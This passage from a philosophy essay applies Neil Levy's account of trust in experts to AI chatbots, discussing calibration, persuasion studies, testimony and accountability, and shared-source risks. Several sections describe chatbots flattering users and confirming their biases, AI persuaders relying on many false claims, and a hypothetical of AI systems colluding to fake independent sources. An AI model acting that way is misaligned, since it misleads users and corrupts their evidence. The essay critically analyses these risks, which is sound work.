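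When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, their ratings would favour the right one about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal confidence would favour it 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, which may have made people's ordinary level of trust look excessive, but that wouldn't explain why participants were so poor at telling the answers apart.

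Longer explanations also misled people, making them more confident but no better at spotting errors. When participants on the multiple-choice tasks rejected a model's answer and chose their own, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. This fits Levy's warning that amateurs who overrule a source on hard questions may lose more than they gain.

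Participants responded sensibly to wording, with the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings for answers where the two happened to match. Participants' ratings then separated right answers from wrong ones better, though their own answers did not become more accurate. This counts against Magnus's view that a chatbot's expressions of doubt can't be informative, because a developer could tie them to something that tracks accuracy. UC Irvine (2025) noted in its summary of the study that chatbots did not do this by default at the time, and until they do, "I am sure" may only reflect a chatbot's style.

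### Persuasiveness and the supply of facts

Levy's point about debaters is unusually easy to test with AI, because chatbots can produce facts and figures faster than any person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, an AI system or a human tried by text to change someone's view on a British policy question, and participants did not know which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics in advance and could win cash prizes.

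Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. The AI systems seem to have done better because they gave more information. Their messages averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

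Accuracy seems to have mattered less than the number of checkable claims. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

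This strongly supports Levy's advice that offering facts and figures is a poor sign of reliability. It fits less well with his view that people ordinarily notice evidence that a source is unreliable. He could reply that the participants had little such evidence, since they were talking to a stranger and could not tell that a statistic was false just by reading it. On his account, they might then have been rational to change their minds even when the claims were false. But this makes sensitivity to unreliability a weak safeguard in a text conversation, where a user may see almost nothing except the claims.

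The result is a limited guide to everyday questions because the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade, and they measured attitudes to policies, not beliefs about facts. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It is unclear whether participants took the number of claims as a sign of expertise. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a longer list may just be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. They did not test whether first teaching people which signs of expertise to rely on and why, as Levy recommends, would help them resist persuasion.

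## How does relying on a chatbot differ from relying on experts and institutions?

On Levy's account, scientific disciplines are reliable because of criticism, which begins before publication. Journal reviewers have different skills and biases from a paper's authors and may notice what the authors missed. Levy admits that this check is flawed, but once the paper is published, many more people can look for mistakes, and in the best cases other researchers try to build on the result or refute it. Findings are most secure when a large and varied group has worked on them for a long time. In his reply to the symposium on *Bad Beliefs*, Levy writes that disciplines lead to the truth, when they do, because they are "conversations".

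This can work even though scientists want prestige, funding and jobs as well as truth. Prestige depends largely on what other scientists think of someone's work, so ambition can encourage researchers to produce results that survive criticism. It can also have the opposite effect. Many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the work, and in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), Levy partly blames this replication crisis on scientists who chose methods that would get papers published over methods that would find the truth.

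Disciplines can also be wrong for a long time. Doctors used to think stomach acid was the main cause of ulcers, and some were so sure that they supported fines for anyone who argued that bacteria caused them. The bacterial theory was right, and Levy notes that its supporters won in the end.

### What a chatbot inherits

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models reliably pass on information that other people have already justified, but don't grasp the justification. If a chatbot repeats what climate scientists have settled, its answer comes indirectly from the process that Levy trusts. Hila worries that people who can get reliable answers will stop trying to understand them. On Levy's premises, this would matter little for a layperson who never understood climate models anyway, but more for experts, because the process depends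 on people who understand a subject well enough to criticise work in it.

However, researchers have criticised only some of the text a chatbot learned from, and not the answer it gives. Much of the training text never went through any review, and a model can combine well-tested claims into a new one that nobody has examined. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research (2026) add that current models often confuse established facts with inference, opinion and speculation. They also point out that people increasingly use AI systems to produce knowledge. New results produced this way have not been tested by earlier criticism.

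Specialists can read a published paper and find its mistakes, but a chatbot's answer usually goes to one person, who may have asked because she didn't know. If the answer is wrong, probably nobody who could tell will ever read it. Levy says most climate scientists can ignore a crank's argument because they expect someone in the right subfield to deal with it if it matters, and they would hear about it if the challenge was serious. A chatbot user can't expect a specialist to deal with errors in an answer that only she has seen.

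Some AI systems compare several sources and review their own reasoning before they answer. This may well reduce errors, but it lacks criticism from someone with different biases. Levy cites evidence that people struggle to find flaws in an argument when they accept its conclusion, so the groups that reason well are those whose members disagree. Whether several AI systems could check one another in this way depends on how similar their mistakes are.

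### The testimony gap

When a scientist publishes a false claim, other people can ask her to explain it and blame her if she can't. In *The Testimony Gap* (2025), the philosophers Sparrow and Flenady argue that a speaker must be open to such demands to give testimony. They thank Levy for comments on a draft, though that doesn't mean he agrees with them.

They start from the widely held view that machines cannot be morally responsible for anything. They explain this by arguing that we can hold something responsible only if it makes sense to think of it as feeling remorse or suffering punishment, and that we recognise such feelings through faces and bodies. They ask what it would mean for something resembling a filing cabinet to feel remorse. A reader can reject this explanation without rejecting the rest of the argument, which depends only on the conclusion that machines aren't responsible.

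Sparrow and Flenady then draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something commits the speaker to other claims and to giving reasons if challenged. Someone who says an object is made entirely of copper is also committed to saying that it conducts electricity and isn't made of aluminium. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no idea that he ought to leave, doesn't really mean what he says. If asserting something means taking responsibility for it, and machines can't take responsibility, then machines can't assert anything or give testimony. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output is "evidentially worthless", giving nobody a reason to believe anything, unless a human being vouches for the machine.

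This seems too strong, as one of Sparrow and Flenady's own examples shows. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "that is red" whenever it sees something red. He allows that a listener who knows the parrot is reliable can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. The squawk is evidence even though the parrot hasn't made a claim. Sparrow and Flenady say that a person who draws such conclusions from a machine is responsible for them herself. That means she is to blame if she is wrong, but it doesn't weaken her evidence.

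Levy's account of deference seems to imply that a chatbot's output can be evidence even if it isn't testimony in Sparrow and Flenady's sense, as long as the user has reason to think the chatbot is reliable.

The grounds for relying on a machine usually come from other people, and the testimony gap argument is more convincing on this point. Sparrow and Flenady say that when people seem to rely on a machine, they are usually relying on someone who has vouched for it, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. This person doesn't have to explain how the machine works. It may be enough that she has watched it perform reliably over time and that her peers regard her judgment as sound. But she remains responsible, and she can't justify herself by citing the machine's output if it turns out to be wrong. The community can also change its mind about whether to accept such assurances, much as later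 judges can overturn a precedent.

This fits well with Levy's view that novices can rarely work out from scratch which experts to trust. Instead, they extend the trust they already have, for instance from a university to the people who hold its degrees. Trust in a chatbot would likewise extend from trust in whoever vouches for it. But a general-purpose chatbot answers questions about almost everything, and it is hard to see who could vouch for all of its answers. A developer that tells users to check important answers is not vouching for them. It may also be unfair to blame an engineer for a false statement about tax law that she never saw and could not have predicted, a problem Sparrow and Flenady raise themselves.

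Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar conclusion on narrower grounds. They say an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. The second requirement reflects their view that assertion is a social practice with norms. Language models that have had only their initial training on text fail the first requirement. Models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, to give correct answers or stick to their sources may meet it, but they still fail the second. Sparrow and Flenady are more sceptical, because they hold that AI outputs have no conceptual content.

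Butlin and Viebahn also point out that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf. A shop might be doing this when its chatbot tells customers about its returns policy, and the customers would know to hold the shop to that policy.

If sanctions matter because they make speakers careful, other measures may be able to replace them. A developer can retrain a model that makes too many mistakes, which could improve its answers whether or not retraining counts as a sanction. But this requires somebody to find the mistakes and have a reason to correct them.

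### Levy on AI authorship

Levy's work on academic authorship gives reason to doubt that a source must be able to answer for everything it says. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, he criticises a rule of the Committee on Publication Ethics. The committee lets researchers use AI if they disclose how, but doesn't let them list an AI system as an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Levy takes this to mean that an author must be able to assert the paper's conclusions, stand behind them as the product of reliable methods, and accept blame if the work is shoddy. He agrees that AI systems can't do this, but argues that many human authors can't either.

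A co-author who analysed the data may barely understand the hypothesis. In a large medical study, nobody may be able to confirm that colleagues collected and analysed all the data properly. Some sciences use models whose development nobody can now trace, so nobody can fully answer for the results. Yet the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to accept accountability for all aspects of the work. Perhaps this means only that authors must be able to get questions about the work investigated. Levy thinks that requirement would be too weak, because a research coordinator who took no part in the research could meet it.

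Levy describes three options:

- Journals could drop accountability and give authorship for any substantial intellectual contribution. They might then have to accept that AI systems can be authors, and that some already should be.
- Journals could enforce the medical editors' rule strictly, which would exclude AI systems and a great many people. Those people might receive a lesser status, which he calls "authorship-lite", and many large studies would have no authors at all.
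- Journals could make authors accountable only for their own contributions. Most people who now count as authors would still qualify, but AI systems would not.

The article leaves the choice between these open, though it describes the last as the least disruptive. In an earlier version on the Practical Ethics blog, Levy wrote more bluntly that it seemed arbitrary to require machines to take responsibility when humans don't have to, although he thought papers should still have some human authors for now.

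According to The Ethics Blog, from a research ethics centre at Uppsala University, Gert Helgesson and William Bülow replied that local accountability is the correct reading of the medical editors' rule. They read the rule as making an author answer for the part she understands, and also requiring her to raise any problem she suspects elsewhere in the study and make sure that someone investigates it. An AI system can't take responsibility in this way, so it can't be an author. The blog's editor, Pär Segerdahl, doubts that ChatGPT makes intellectual contributions, because the researchers judge whether its objections are any good. This seems too quick, since an objection can improve a paper no matter who judges it.

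Readers can rationally believe a paper that no single author can answer for. This seems to show that rational belief in testimony doesn't always require one speaker to answer for the whole claim, though Levy doesn't draw that conclusion himself. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that people still answer for the parts. The statistician can defend the statistics, and on Helgesson and Bülow's reading every author has a duty to report suspected problems. By contrast, perhaps no one answers for any part of a chatbot's output, unless it cites a source whose author does. Levy also suggests that accountability may belong to the scientific community as a whole. No such community normally examines a chatbot's answer to one user, and this seems a more important difference than the chatbot's inability to feel remorse.

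### Whose interests the chatbot serves

Levy doesn't apply his point about benevolent informants to chatbots. The obvious way to do so is to ask about the developer, which decides how the chatbot behaves and makes money from it.

A developer has some reason to make its chatbot accurate, because customers may leave if it misleads them. But they will leave only over mistakes they notice, and they may also leave if it tells them things they don't want to hear. Marchal and colleagues warn that personalised AI systems may flatter users and confirm their biases, and that users may find a system pedantic if it offers other points of view. Flattery is a particular problem on Levy's account, because benevolence and plausibility are two of the three things he says people track. A chatbot that agrees with a user seems benevolent because it appears to share her values, and plausible because what it tells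 her fits what she already believes, but neither makes it more likely to be right.

Users may not think about the developer at all. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) note in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* that people tend to see language models as unbiased experts.

A financial interest doesn't show that a source is wrong, and Levy points out that many climate scientists depend on grants. He thinks novices can rarely tell which interests have distorted an expert's work. The tobacco industry, for example, paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. A reader could have checked every finding and still been misled. A chatbot could mislead people in the same way, through which facts it included, even if each of its statements was true.

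Public institutions also have this problem, since lobbying and politics influence official advisers, as Levy says. His advice that institutions should win trust by deserving it could apply to chatbot developers too, but users would need a way to tell whether a company deserved it.

### When everyone asks the same source

Most people who use chatbots rely on one of a few models, so their mistakes are less independent than if they had asked different people. Levy stresses that agreement among experts adds evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently. An expert who would have agreed with a colleague whatever she said adds no evidence by agreeing.

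An invented example shows what people could lose. Five members of a committee vote on a yes/no question, and the majority decides.

| How the members decide | Each member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses her own judgment, with independent errors | 80% | 94% |
| All ask the same chatbot and get the same answer | 90% | 90% |
| Each asks a different chatbot, with independent errors | 90% | 99% |

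Each member of the committee does better by asking a chatbot than by using her own judgment, but the committee as a whole does worse if they all ask the same one. Outsiders can also misread the vote. If five people with independent errors all agree, an observer who started with no view can be about 99.9 per cent sure that they are right. If they all asked the same chatbot, she should be only 90 per cent sure, and she may not know that they did.

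The difference is less clear-cut in practice. People who don't use chatbots still read the same newspapers and textbooks as one another, and a chatbot can give different answers to different users. Scientists also have to rely on each other, and Levy thinks an outsider can't easily judge when they rely on each other too much.

A shared source has the advantage that its developer can correct a mistake for everybody at once. Guingrich and colleagues worry about the same power, because an update to a popular model could shift many people's beliefs in one direction. They call it "belief offloading" when people rely on an AI system to form or revise a belief for them. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it recommends Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. She keeps shopping there and comes to see herself as rather posh, though her own values might have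 led her to Aldi. They offer concepts and examples but no measurements, so it is unclear how often this happens.

AI systems could also make agreement look more independent than it is. Marchal and colleagues imagine an AI system that finds a fictional story about a company's collapse on social media and reports it as news. Other AI systems then repeat the report. They add that AI systems might collude to produce content that seems to come from several independent sources. This would be a form of epistemic pollution, since people reasonably give more weight to a claim when several sources make it.

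The loss of independence could do more damage within science. If authors, reviewers and later critics all consult the same model, they may all miss the same mistakes. Levy trusts published research because its critics have different skills and biases. On his account, then, sharing one model would weaken the process that makes research worth repeating in a chatbot's answers.

### What Levy's approach would recommend

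Levy's remedy for bad beliefs is mainly to improve the environment in which people form them. In *No Trespassing!* he compares this with the history of trade. As societies grew and people dealt more often with strangers, they could no longer rely on personal reputation to judge whether goods were sound or a buyer would pay. Governments introduced some safeguards, and others, such as trade associations and stock exchanges, developed from below. Levy wants similar mechanisms for knowledge, so that signs of trustworthiness match reliability better. He also warns against giving governments, companies or individuals too much power in the process.

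For chatbots, this would probably mean testing by outsiders. Levy says a novice can easily observe ChatGPT's performance, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all when it breaks down. But users often can't see that a fluent answer is false, so people with the right expertise have to look for such mistakes. Marchal and colleagues propose that AI systems meet an agreed standard in each domain before people use them widely there. Experts would supervise the tests, which would include deliberate attempts to make the systems fail, and the public would help decide how much error is acceptable in areas such as medicine and law. An evaluator who published the results would also be vouching for the system within a definite area, which would meet part of Sparrow and Flenady's demand.

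Marchal and colleagues also suggest that chatbots should mark how well supported a statement is, with one visual sign for a consensus in peer-reviewed research and another for a claim taken from blogs. This suits Levy's approach because users would not have to assess the evidence themselves, though the signs would have to be accurate. Marchal and colleagues also propose that AI systems provide an audit trail, giving the evidence for a conclusion and what would overturn it, but this is less useful to laypeople. The researchers accept that users may ignore a complicated explanation, or trust the system more just because it gave one. Specialists could make better use of audit trails and criticise answers that would otherwise have gone unexamined. Public records of major updates and retractions would help them too.

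Marchal and colleagues have not tested whether these measures would improve people's beliefs. They also work for a company that develops chatbots, so Levy's concern about interests is a reason for outsiders to judge whether such companies meet the standards.

Outside testing would help only people who trusted the testers. Levy raises this objection to relying on experts who rate other experts, since a novice must then decide which raters to believe. Someone who distrusts universities and regulators may not care what they say about a chatbot. Levy suggests that people listen more to those who share their values, as evangelicals might to a pastor who accepts evolution. Several competent evaluators, each respected in a different community, might therefore reach more people than a single official one. But unreliable developers could set up their own evaluators. Levy notes that people who spread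 doubt about climate science have already created institutions and prizes that imitate the scientific ones.
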